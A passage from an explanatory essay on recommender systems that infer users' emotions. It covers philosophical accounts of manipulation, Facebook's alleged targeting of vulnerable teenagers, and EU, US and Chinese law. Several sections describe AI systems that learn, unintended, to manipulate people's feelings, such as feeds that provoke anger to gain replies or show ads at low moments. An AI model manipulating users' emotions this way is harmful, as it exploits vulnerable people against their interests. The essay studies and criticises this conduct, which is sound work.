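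This makes the anger feed manipulative, because it selects posts to get replies, whether or not they give anyone a good reason to reply. The shopping feed is manipulative too, even if the girl knows how it works. The music service is manipulative if it plays whatever keeps the listener subscribed, but probably not if it tells her she seems tense and offers her something slower.

A feed ranked by engagement is just as indifferent when it shows someone a neighbour's garden, so Klenk's definition may count too many feeds as manipulative. He acknowledges a similar risk with generative AI systems. He also doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, since parents often manipulate small children for good reasons. So calling the anger feed manipulative in his sense doesn't settle whether the company has done anything wrong.

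### Four things to check

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses mainly on software that manipulates people without its designers intending it to. It examines four features that a definition of manipulation might include and explains the difficulties with each, but does not offer a single definition.

A system has an incentive to change someone's feelings if doing so would increase its reward in training. A causal diagram would have a path from what the system shows, through the person's feelings, to the reward. The system may never act on this incentive, perhaps because it has too little data.

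*Intent.* A system intends an effect if its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that effect serves its objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that this definition does not settle whether software has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call the influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully agree, and coercion if they know and don't agree. Coercion seems too strong a word for baby advertisements that Zaire can scroll past.

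*Harm.* An influence harms someone if she would have been better off without it. "Without it" is often hard to define, as in the earlier problem of choosing a baseline for preference shifts.

| | Calm songs | Shopping videos | Learned anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence? | Only if the service conceals it | Yes, if the company conceals it | No, while nobody knows |
| Indifferent to reasons? | Depends on how it picks songs | Yes | Yes |
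| Incentive | Yes, if calm people listen longer | Yes, if low teenagers watch or buy more | Yes, because angry people reply |
| Intent | Yes, if built to soothe | Yes, if built to catch low moods | Needs testing |
| Covertness | Low if the app explains itself | High | High |
| Harm | Probably none | Likely | Depends on the post and the person |

Carroll and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for intent by changing the effects of a system's actions and seeing whether it adapts to keep its influence. Suppose anger stopped producing replies and embarrassment started to. If the feed switched to embarrassing posts, it would be using people's feelings to get replies. If it kept showing angry posts, it might be doing so for another reason, such as a large supply of them. This test is fairly easy to meet, because almost any ranking model would switch after engineers retrained it on the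 new data.

It is plausible that angry content spreads partly because recommenders have learned to favour it, though what people post and how networks pass it on could also be responsible. Companies have had to demote angry posts deliberately.

The shopping feed does badly on every test. For the anger feed, the label "manipulation" may matter less than what the company does once it learns that the feed makes people angry. A man whose feed makes him furious every evening is just as badly off even though nobody planned it, and the company can fix the problem the same way whatever it is called.

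### Emotion and reasoning

It is tempting to say that using someone's feelings is manipulative because feelings get in the way of reasoning. The philosopher Lydia Farina starts from nearly the opposite idea. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, argues that emotions take part in reasoning, and that this is why access to them is so powerful. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

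1. Suitably designed AI systems can change people's emotions.
2. Emotions influence how people decide what to do.
3. Such systems can therefore interfere with people's decisions.
4. People act autonomously only if they can weigh up their own motives, so this interference can make them less autonomous.

Farina considers two theories of what emotions do. In one, an emotion is a moral judgement, and people find reasons for it afterwards. In the other, emotions help people notice what they value. Someone's anger at a racist joke, for example, draws her attention to how much she cares about fairness.

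Farina thinks the argument works with either theory, but it is more convincing with the second. If emotions are the judgements and reasons always come afterwards, nobody can be said to bypass a person's reasoning, because even honest persuaders have to work through her emotions. If emotions point to what matters, a badly timed one can point to the wrong thing. A girl who feels low because her friends have left her out may start to think she needs new clothes.

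Ordinary persuasion also appeals to emotion. Charities show photographs of hungry children, and governments put pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government would have to explain the psychology behind such pictures to avoid hiding its influence. Susser and colleagues reply that it wouldn't, because smokers can easily guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. But if the alcohol industry turned out to have bribed officials to use the pictures so that smokers would drink instead, the public would rightly feel manipulated.

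It also helps to ask whether the emotion is about the decision. Fear of lung disease is a sensible response to a cigarette. The girl is sad about her friends, and the shopping feed uses that sadness to sell her something unrelated. This test explains why a frightening photograph can be fair and a cheerful advertisement can be unfair. It is imperfect, because people sometimes have good reason to buy themselves a treat after a bad day.

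### What inference adds

A recommender that infers feelings can choose whom to show something to and when, and it can learn from the reaction, whereas a charity's poster shows the same photograph to everyone who walks past. A good salesman can do all three, but only with one customer at a time, and the customer can see him watching.

Suppose people feel low 10 per cent of the time, and buy something after 3 per cent of the advertisements they see when low but only 1 per cent of those they see otherwise. (These numbers are invented.) Advertisements shown at random produce sales

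0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.2 per cent

of the time. With perfect knowledge of people's moods, the advertiser could show them only to people who feel low and raise the rate to 3 per cent, or two and a half times as many sales from each advertisement. Even software with the error rates in the earlier example of melancholy videos, which caught 60 per cent of low moods and wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the others, would raise it to 1.36 per cent, about 14 per cent better than chance.

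Farina points out that recognising an emotion both before and after trying to change it would help a manipulator see whether the attempt worked. In her example, a recommender finds that an article once made someone angry and led her to post a comment that drew many replies. It then looks for similar articles, because her anger keeps her on the platform. If the system can count her comments, it doesn't need to infer her emotion again. It can keep whatever worked for each person and drop the rest.

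### Facebook and teenagers

On 1 May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document about young people's emotions. According to The Conversation's *Protecting young people's privacy as Facebook claims it can identify their anxieties*, the research covered 6.4 million young people at school, at university and in work. Facebook claimed it could tell when they felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious", "useless" or "a failure". *The Australian* said the document described how advertisers could use Facebook to reach teenagers as young as 14 at vulnerable moments.

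Facebook admitted that the document existed but disputed its purpose, as Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets 'insecure' teens* reported. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, the company called the newspaper's premise misleading and wrote that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said an Australian researcher had analyzed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had ever used the analysis to target ads. It also admitted that someone had shared the research with an advertiser and that it had not gone through the company's usual review.

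Facebook accepts that the research took place and that an advertiser saw it, but denies that the research led to targeting. Susser and colleagues say the practice the newspaper described would be manipulative "beyond any doubt", and that the only question is whether Facebook engaged in it.

Facebook's denial also does not rule out a milder use of the data. The Conversation reports that young people tended to express "anticipatory emotions" early in the week and "reflective emotions" at the weekend. An advertiser could use those averages to choose a day for a campaign without knowing how any particular teenager felt, which would fit Facebook's description of the data.

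Sarah Wynn-Williams, who worked on public policy at Facebook from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017, makes a much stronger allegation. She testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state* quotes her as saying that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt "worthless or helpless or like a failure" and shared this with advertisers. She suggested that if a girl deleted a selfie, an advertiser might see that as a good moment to sell her a beauty product.

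Wynn-Williams (2025) went further a week later in her written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*. She wrote that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her time at the company, and that Meta "systematically" identified teenagers in a fragile emotional state and sold access to them. The system she described drew on posts people had written or deleted, photos, private conversations and information bought from data brokers. Her account directly contradicts Facebook's 2017 statement.

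The public sources she cites are much weaker than the allegation. One is marketing research from 2016 about how brands can "tap into emotions", which advertisers have always tried to do. The other is a patent application for inferring people's personality traits, rather than their passing moods, from their posts. Like Spotify's patent on analysing voices, it doesn't show that the company used the idea. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the hearing that a document she had provided showed Facebook's advertising division developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers. That could be better evidence, but it is a senator's description, and it doesn't show that Facebook used the tools.

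Before the hearing, Meta had described her memoir as a "mix of out-of-date and previously reported claims" and false accusations about its executives, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*. A claim can be out of date or previously reported whether or not it is true. Her job gave her access to senior executives, but she worked in policy, not on the advertising software. Meta's advertising records could be better evidence if they showed whether teenagers were more likely to see particular advertisements after deleting a selfie or writing an unhappy post.

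### What people in Britain think

For *On manipulation by emotional AI* (2024), Bakir, Laffer and colleagues ran ten online focus groups in 2021 with 46 British adults, who discussed a fictional story about everyday life with technology that detects and responds to emotions. Some people liked the technology, including a woman who thought that emotionally targeted posts were relevant and "not really intrusive". Others disliked the whole idea. "It's a human emotion. We own it," said a man who knew about this kind of profiling from a previous job. Participants worried about manipulation mostly when discussing social media and toys that respond to a child's feelings.

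The team then surveyed 2,068 adults across the UK in the summer of 2022. The social media question was about deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people) and automated accounts that spread emotional messages. 19 per cent were comfortable with people using these to promote political and social causes, and 59 per cent were uncomfortable. These answers are sometimes relevant to what a feed shows, but they don't measure attitudes to a feed that infers people's mood.

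The question about toys comes closer, as it described one that would interpret emotion in a child's voice and, for example, try to cheer up a sad child. Of the people asked, 38 per cent were comfortable with this, 34 per cent were uncomfortable and 28 per cent were unsure. But 68 per cent were concerned about where the data would go and who might use it, such as advertisers selling more toys, and 63 per cent were concerned about what the toy might say to the child.

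These results suggest that many people object less to a machine that responds to feelings than to a company that profits from them. The survey's wording may exaggerate the difference, though. People had to agree or disagree with statements such as "I would have concerns", and survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given. The social media question also called the technology "digital manipulation tools", which would make most people wary. Bakir and colleagues did the survey before ChatGPT came out, so attitudes may have changed since.

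### Agreeing to an influence that works best unnoticed

A woman who hates injections can ask the nurse to distract her. The distraction works best if she doesn't notice it, but she has still agreed to it. She knows what the nurse is trying to do and wants the same thing. Someone could similarly agree to let a music service calm them down after work without announcing each change of song. Carroll and colleagues give the similar example of someone asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics.

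A person can consent to a kind of influence without noticing every instance of it. But Farina describes three ways consent to emotional technology can fail. The person may not know about the technology. She may be someone who would refuse if asked. Or she may know that the software reads her emotions but not what it predicts from them or why. The third is probably the most common problem with long terms of service. A user might accept that an app estimates her mood to "personalise her experience" without realising that it also estimates when she is most likely to buy something.

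One way to check for manipulation is to imagine telling the person the purpose. A listener who knows that an app plays slow songs to calm her can still enjoy them and feel calmer. It is hard to imagine a company telling a teenager, "You seem unhappy, so here are some clothes." If a company would not want to explain its purpose to the people it influences, it can't reasonably claim that they have agreed. Even with an explanation, a fifteen-year-old may be too young to give meaningful consent.

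Knowing is not enough, either. Zaire knows about the baby advertisements, but she hasn't agreed to them and they still affect her. She needs a way to turn them off without giving up the whole service.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask people what influence they want, with questions such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. A platform could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Neither answer is enough on its own, because people can't foresee everything they will come to value, and someone whose feed has led them to believe conspiracy theories may approve of the change. Their approval would be more convincing if they had also agreed to the change beforehand. A platform that earns money from users' time also has a reason not to ask these questions, or to ignore users who say they want to spend less time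 there.

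## What the law covers and what it misses

The law treats estimating a user's mood from her face very differently from estimating it from her viewing history, even when the app uses the result in the same way. Suppose a large video app in the EU has two versions that estimate when a user is feeling low. One analyses her face through the phone's front camera, and the other uses only her viewing history, as in the earlier example of a user who finished four sad clips. Both versions estimate an 80 per cent chance that she is low tonight. They then show her melancholy videos that keep people watching when they feel low, and save some advertisements for her bad evenings.

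### Her face counts and her viewing history doesn't

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A recommender that infers users' emotions from camera footage of them clearly fits this definition.

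Inferring emotion from a person's viewing history probably doesn't count as using biometric data, even though watching videos is behaviour. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe behavioural biometrics as the way people move, such as their walk, their eye movements or the rhythm of their typing. Software that infers emotion from how someone types is using biometric data, but software that infers it from what they have written is not. A list of finished videos is much more like the written text.

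Engineers could turn the history version into an emotion recognition system without noticing. Adding the speed and pressure of the user's swipes would probably be enough, because swiping is a movement, just as typing is. Software that detects a smile counts as emotion recognition only if it also infers that the person is happy. The definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a company might be tempted to rename its "low mood" label "tiredness". The Commission warns against a similar dodge, calling an angry emotion an angry attitude.

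### At work and at school

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Someone using the camera version at home is outside the ban, but a school that required its pupils to use it would break the law. The European Commission draws the same distinction for a language-learning app that infers emotions. It also says that a call centre may not track its employees' anger by voice, though the ban doesn't cover tracking its customers' anger. The medical exception is too narrow for an employer to use it to look for burnout or depression among staff.

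The wording of this ban doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission interprets the ban as covering only emotions inferred from such data, to match the Act's definition of emotion recognition. But its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the ban means. If the court took the text literally, a school that inferred its pupils' moods from their viewing history would also be breaking the law.

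### A notice now, the rest in December 2027

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal, but Annex III of the Act lists it as "high-risk". The company behind a high-risk system must manage its risks, document and test it, and arrange for people to oversee it. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, interpret the category broadly enough to include smartwatch software that detects feelings from heart rate. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only minor tasks, but the law firm Cuatrecasas points out that systems that profile people never qualify. The camera version profiles people, so it is high-risk.

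The company doesn't have to meet those requirements yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, citing late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems.

The duty to inform people was not postponed, and since 2 August 2026 Article 50(3) has required any organisation that uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that the organisation must give this notice no later than a person's first exposure to the system. The notice can be a written message, an icon or a spoken announcement. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* gives the maximum fine for failing to provide it as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover,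 whichever is higher.

So the camera version needs a notice today, but the history version doesn't need one under this article, now or later. Even the camera notice may not tell the user much. "This app uses your camera to estimate your mood" describes how the system works, but leaves out that the company holds certain advertisements for evenings when she is sad. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* stresses that giving the notice doesn't make the system lawful, because the Act's bans still apply.

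### Four conditions for a ban

Article 5(1)(a), the ban on harmful manipulation, could reach either version because it doesn't depend on biometric data. The European Commission breaks it down into four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. A company puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
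3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The app easily meets the first. The Commission includes systems that learned manipulative techniques by themselves under the second, even though its wording seems to require that someone intended to manipulate people. It cites Carroll, Chan and colleagues' paper on the subject. A feed that learned to make people angry could therefore qualify, unless the effect is incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The ban can also cover influence that people notice but can't resist. On this point, the law is closer to Klenk's view than to that of Susser and colleagues.

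The third condition is harder to meet. The Commission looks for a substantial effect on someone's choices. This is judged by how an average member of the targeted group would respond, although authorities may consider particular people when the manipulation is personalised. Two extra minutes spent watching sad videos would be a weak case, while a purchase someone makes only because the app prompted her at a vulnerable moment would be a stronger one.

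Most feeds would not meet the fourth condition, which requires significant harm. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission accepts that psychological harm may build up slowly. But short-lived, reversible effects count for less unless they happen often, so the extra anger that Piccardi and colleagues measured while people scrolled would probably not qualify. The number of people affected also matters, but the effect on each person must still be significant. The article therefore does not prohibit a feed that makes a hundred million people imperceptibly sadder, though it might prohibit one that badly depresses 1 per cent of its users and has no effect on most of the others.

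Estimating moods could weaken a company's defence that it couldn't have foreseen harm to a user. The Commission says that a provider may be unable to foresee someone's depression when it results from events in her life that the provider doesn't know about. That excuse is reasonable for an ordinary video app, but much less convincing from a company whose software estimated an 80 per cent chance that she was feeling low and then chose her videos accordingly.

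Breaking this ban or the one on emotion recognition at work and school can bring a fine of up to €35 million, or up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for companies whose turnover exceeds €500 million. Both bans took effect in February 2025, and authorities could enforce them from that August. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written early in 2026, found that no authority had announced any action under them.

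### Who counts as vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only where there is material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

The list doesn't include feeling low, and the European Commission says that loneliness and grievances are not covered because anyone can experience them. This provision doesn't protect the woman whose father died in March if the app exploits her grief, though Article 5(1)(a) might. Long-term depression could count as a disability, since the Act's definition includes lasting mental impairments. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may also be covered.

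The fifteen-year-old whose feed shows her shopping videos when she feels low is better protected, because her age is enough to qualify her for protection. The Commission's examples include systems that use addictive reward schedules to keep young people dependent on a service, with possible harms such as depression, body dissatisfaction and eating disorders. The Commission also says that harm too minor to count for an adult may be significant for a child. Buying a few T-shirts she didn't need would probably still not count as significant harm, but months of videos that made her hate her appearance might.

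### The Commission's own music service

The European Commission separates manipulation from lawful persuasion in section 3.5 of its guidelines. Persuasion is open about its aims, gives people accurate information and leaves them able to decide. A system that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge, to give them better support, uses persuasion, but one that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them goods at higher prices when they are most likely to buy manipulates them.

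The second example is very close to the video app's advertisements. The Commission rightly calls this practice manipulation, and most people would object to it, but Article 5(1)(a) doesn't ban it unless the harm is significant. Paying €10 too much for a pair of headphones isn't significant harm, so the practice remains legal under that article in all but the worst cases.

It also considers an online music platform that recognises listeners' emotions and recommends songs to match, "while avoiding excessive exposure to depressive songs". It concludes that the platform is not reasonably likely to cause significant harm, because people are just listening to music and nothing is leading them into depression or anxiety.

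This is sensible, but the platform in the Commission's example already has a safeguard. The example doesn't cover an app that plays sad songs to every unhappy listener and then plays more because the listener finished the first. The Commission also lists the example among systems that escape the ban for lack of harm, which doesn't show that matching songs to moods is fair. If the platform infers emotions from faces or voices, it still has to give notice and will become subject to the high-risk rules in 2027.

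### Whether a mood is health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers both versions of the app, because an estimate of a named user's mood is personal data even if it is wrong. The company needs a legal basis for making the estimate and must explain what it will be used for. The user can ask for a copy. If the estimate belongs to one of the GDPR's special categories, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation, stricter rules apply and the company will normally need the user's explicit consent.

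The GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely, and the European Commission notes that the AI Act's definition of biometric data has no such requirement. Software that infers sadness from a face without identifying the person may therefore handle biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

Health is the more promising category. The GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals information about their health status. In three rulings, the Court of Justice has read the special categories broadly:

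- In 2022, in a case about a Lithuanian official's declaration of interests, it held that publishing the name of a person's partner can reveal sexual orientation, so data that discloses something sensitive only by deduction is still sensitive.
- In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.
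- In 2024, in a dispute between two German pharmacists, it held that online orders for non-prescription medicines are health data, even though a customer may be buying for somebody else.

None of these cases was about moods, but they rule out two defences a video app might offer: that its estimate is only a guess, and that it never set out to learn about anyone's health. A classifier that flags users as depressed is almost certainly producing health data, even if most of its flags are wrong. A single estimate that someone felt low one evening is less clearly health data, because healthy people often have low evenings. But a court would probably find a year of stored estimates at least as revealing as an order for cough medicine.

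It is unclear how far this rule reaches. If a viewing log is health data whenever someone *could* infer depression from it, then nearly every log is health data, and every personalised service needs explicit consent. A narrower reading would apply the rule only once the company makes or uses the inference. This would be more practical, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2023 ruling that intentions don't matter. The legislation could also change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that the EU institutions were still considering a separate package of GDPR amendments, after governments postponed a vote because they disagreed about its contents.

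### Rules for the feed

The Digital Services Act regulates platforms regardless of what they infer about users. It applies in full to a video app where users upload their own clips, but a music service with a licensed catalogue is usually not an "online platform" as the Act defines it, so most of the Act's rules do not apply to it.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the strictest duties. They must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person. That version couldn't use a camera reading of the user's emotions or their viewing history. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious harm to people's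 mental well-being.

The option of a feed without profiling is only useful if people can find it and it stays selected. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands a direct way to choose such a feed, and to keep that choice in place instead of returning them to the profiled feed. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case.

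The systemic-risk rules have become the EU's main tool against addictive design. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken these rules through its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spent on the app at night, and suggested that the company might have to change the basic design of its service. TikTok can reply before any final ruling. Because the Commission doesn't have to prove what TikTok infers about its users' feelings, this approach is much more practical than the AI Act for a feed that learns only from behaviour.

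Advertising has firmer limits. Platforms may not use profiling to target advertisements at users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, or use special categories of data to target them at anyone. If low mood is health data, the app's practice of saving advertisements for bad evenings is illegal in both versions, even with the user's consent. If it isn't, these rules allow the practice for adults. The fifteen-year-old is protected from targeted advertisements in either case, but the feed may still recommend an ordinary creator's video about a shopping trip to her, because it isn't an advertisement.

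### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may be the best existing law for cases like the headphones example. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make consumers take commercial decisions they otherwise wouldn't, and the European Commission points out that it doesn't require significant harm. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission counted continuing to scroll through a feed as such a decision. But the directive is general, and national authorities have to apply it case by case.

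On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace it with the Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the draft would ban all traders, not just platforms, from using online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

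The draft would also expand the directive's test for vulnerability, which refers to infirmity, age or credulity. It would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which seems to fit the recently bereaved woman closely. She is not on the AI Act's list of vulnerable people, but this test could cover her.

But the draft leaves out the rule that would help her most, a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. According to the blog, this ban was the preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment. Article 12 only extends to other traders the two limits that already bind platforms, on minors and on special categories of data.

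The package does address addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, report that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a child-safety law the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU texts to use that term in their operative provisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, writes that users would be able to turn off addictive features. The campaign group EDRi had asked for much more in February, in *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026). EDRi wanted the law to presume that addictive design is unfair when it uses emotional profiling, which would have covered both versions of the app. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an EDRi adviser, welcomes parts of the draft in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users.

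None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so 2028 looks like the earliest realistic date for them to apply.

### American states and China

The United States has no federal law like the GDPR, and state laws mostly cover particular groups of people or kinds of data.

California's 2024 law on addictive feeds restricts feeds that use information associated with a minor or her device to select or rank users' posts for her, unless a parent agrees. The law applies whether that information came from a camera or a viewing log, so it covers both versions of the app, but only when the user is a minor. New York passed a similar law the same year, but it could take effect only after the state's attorney general issued detailed rules.

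NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of it. The judges thought that whether a personalised feed is expression depends on how that feed works, which an association couldn't establish for all its members. They did block a requirement to let children hide the number of likes on posts. Because the ruling came at an early stage, individual companies can still argue that their own feeds are speech.

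State laws on bodily data make the same distinction as the AI Act. Illinois has required written consent for scans of face geometry since 2008 and lets people sue over violations. Its law could cover systems that infer emotions through a camera, but in 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Facebook under the law because the face data couldn't identify anyone. A system that infers mood without ever identifying its users might also fall outside the law.

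California added neural data to its list of sensitive information in 2024. The addition covers only data from measuring a person's nervous system and expressly excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. It therefore covers recordings from a headset that measures brain activity, but not the output of software like TRIBE, which predicts a typical brain's response to a video without scanning the viewer. Colorado's law of the same year is even narrower, because it protects neural data only when someone uses it for identification.

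Washington State's 2023 My Health My Data Act protects information about a person's mental health even when a company has used an algorithm to derive it from non-health data. Of all these state laws, it comes closest to covering the history version for adults, although a company could argue that one evening of low mood is not a matter of health.

China's rules are the broadest. Since March 2022, its provisions on recommendation algorithms have prohibited models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Services must let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics, and choose or delete the tags the system uses to describe them. If "low mood" is one of those tags, the user can remove it, regardless of how the app arrived at it. A learned vector with no labels would be harder to edit. The provisions also require companies to promote "mainstream values",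 so the state influences what users see as well as protecting them from manipulation.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require providers of human-like AI companions to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when either became extreme. A law banning all emotional inference would rule out this kind of protection.

### How wide the rules should be

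The argument for wider rules is that both versions of the app do the same thing to the user. If anything, the version without a camera needs stricter rules, because its users are less likely to know that their moods are being estimated. An app usually needs permission to use a phone's camera, and the AI Act also requires a notice. The viewing log is always on, needs no separate permission and gives no sign that anyone is using it to estimate moods. A company can avoid the high-risk rules by dropping the camera, and it may lose little by doing so because faces are a poor guide to feelings.

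There is a good argument for limiting the law to emotions inferred from biometric data. People can decide what to watch, but they can't easily control their faces or heartbeats, and a camera in the bedroom records far more than their mood. Biometric data also gives lawyers a fairly clear boundary. A law covering any inference of emotion would have to define inference, which is difficult because a recommender can respond to sadness without having a variable for it. A broad definition would cover every personalised feed, while a narrow one would cover only companies that explicitly record users' moods.

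Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing EU law already deals with the harms the Digital Fairness Act is meant to address, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They are largely right about the fifteen-year-old's advertisements. But when a system chooses an adult's advertisements based on her low mood, her protection depends on an unsettled question about health data. A clear rule would help both her and the companies.

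The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) adds that rules on vulnerability can reduce privacy, because a company that has to avoid exploiting sad people may feel obliged to find out who is sad. The Digital Fairness Act's drafters saw a version of this problem. Their limits on personalised advertising and pricing state that traders needn't process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it lets a company avoid some duties by not checking. A ban on *using* an estimate of someone's mood to sell them things avoids the problem, because a company that never makes the estimate already complies.

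Free expression is a serious objection in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. It left open whether the same is true of a feed whose algorithm responds only to how users behave. The history version might be such a feed, but a company could easily add editorial standards and claim the protection. Users have an interest in free expression too. A rule that discouraged platforms from showing sad videos to sad people could hide not only the break-up clips but also a bereavement group's posts, which someone who has just lost her father may want to see.

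Laws restricting the use of mood estimates in advertising are easier to defend against free-speech challenges than laws about what a feed may show, because they regulate a commercial practice and leave every video available. American courts also give advertising less protection than other speech.

The hardest objection to answer is that wider rules would be vague. A company cannot be sure what "addictive", "manipulate" or "significant harm" covers, and if it risks a fine of 7 per cent of turnover, it will probably either remove harmless features or hire lawyers to defend harmful ones. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, support much of the proposal but think parts of its text need clarifying. But companies can design around precise rules, as the biometric definition shows. So far the EU has combined the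 two approaches, with general bans for the worst cases and specific duties for things a regulator can check, such as whether a feed without profiling exists.

The table shows how the main rules apply to the two versions in December 2026.

| Rule | Camera version | Viewing-history version | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban at work and in education | Yes, if an employer or school uses it | No, on the Commission's reading | Yes |
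| AI Act: high-risk duties | Yes | No | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: notice to users | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI Act: harmful manipulation | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm | Yes |
| AI Act: exploiting vulnerability | Only for listed groups, with significant harm | Same | Yes |
| GDPR: general duties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR: health data | Likely for depression, unclear for one evening | Same | Yes |
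| Digital Services Act: feed without profiling, systemic risk | Yes, on very large platforms | Same | Yes |
| Digital Services Act: limits on targeted advertising | For minors, and for adults if mood is health data | Same | Yes |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | If it distorts a commercial decision | Same | Yes |
| Digital Fairness Act | Probably, if it manipulates consumers | Same | No, a proposal |
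| California: addictive feeds | Minors only | Minors only | Mostly, with legal challenges |
| Illinois: face scans | Possibly, if the scan can identify people | No | Yes |
| California: neural data | No | No | Yes |
| Washington: health data | If it reveals mental health | Same | Yes |
| China: recommendation algorithms | Yes | Yes | Yes |

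## Uses that could serve the user, and proposed safeguards

The law limits how a company may use people's emotions, but the company still chooses what to optimize its feed for. A feed that accounted for people's emotions could distinguish someone who watched a film to the end because they enjoyed it from someone who was too upset to look away.

### Better targets than engagement

The simplest alternative is to ask users directly. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) reports that Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and that YouTube asks how satisfied they were with earlier recommendations. Very few users see these questions, so engineers train a model to predict how each user would answer for every other item, then add the prediction to the ranking sum. Someone who watches an hour of celebrity gossip every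 night but always reports that it was a waste of time would start to see less of it.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model of this kind increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. The model predicts how users would answer "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). That question doesn't cover how people feel or whether their time was well spent. Someone going through a divorce could truthfully give every break-up video the top rating and feel worse after each one. Using the survey also turned out to be good for Meta's business, so the results don't show what a company would do if survey answers favored showing people less content.

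Wellbeing is a more ambitious target, and researchers disagree about how to define it. Stray and colleagues call long-term wellbeing a major open problem for recommenders. People may take three to six months to adjust fully to a change in a feed, and their satisfaction with life depends mostly on things other than the feed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, a company would need about 39,000 survey answers from each of two groups. If one user in fifty answered, it would have to run the test on about four million people. Wellbeing surveys are therefore more useful for checking a new feed than for choosing which clip to show next.

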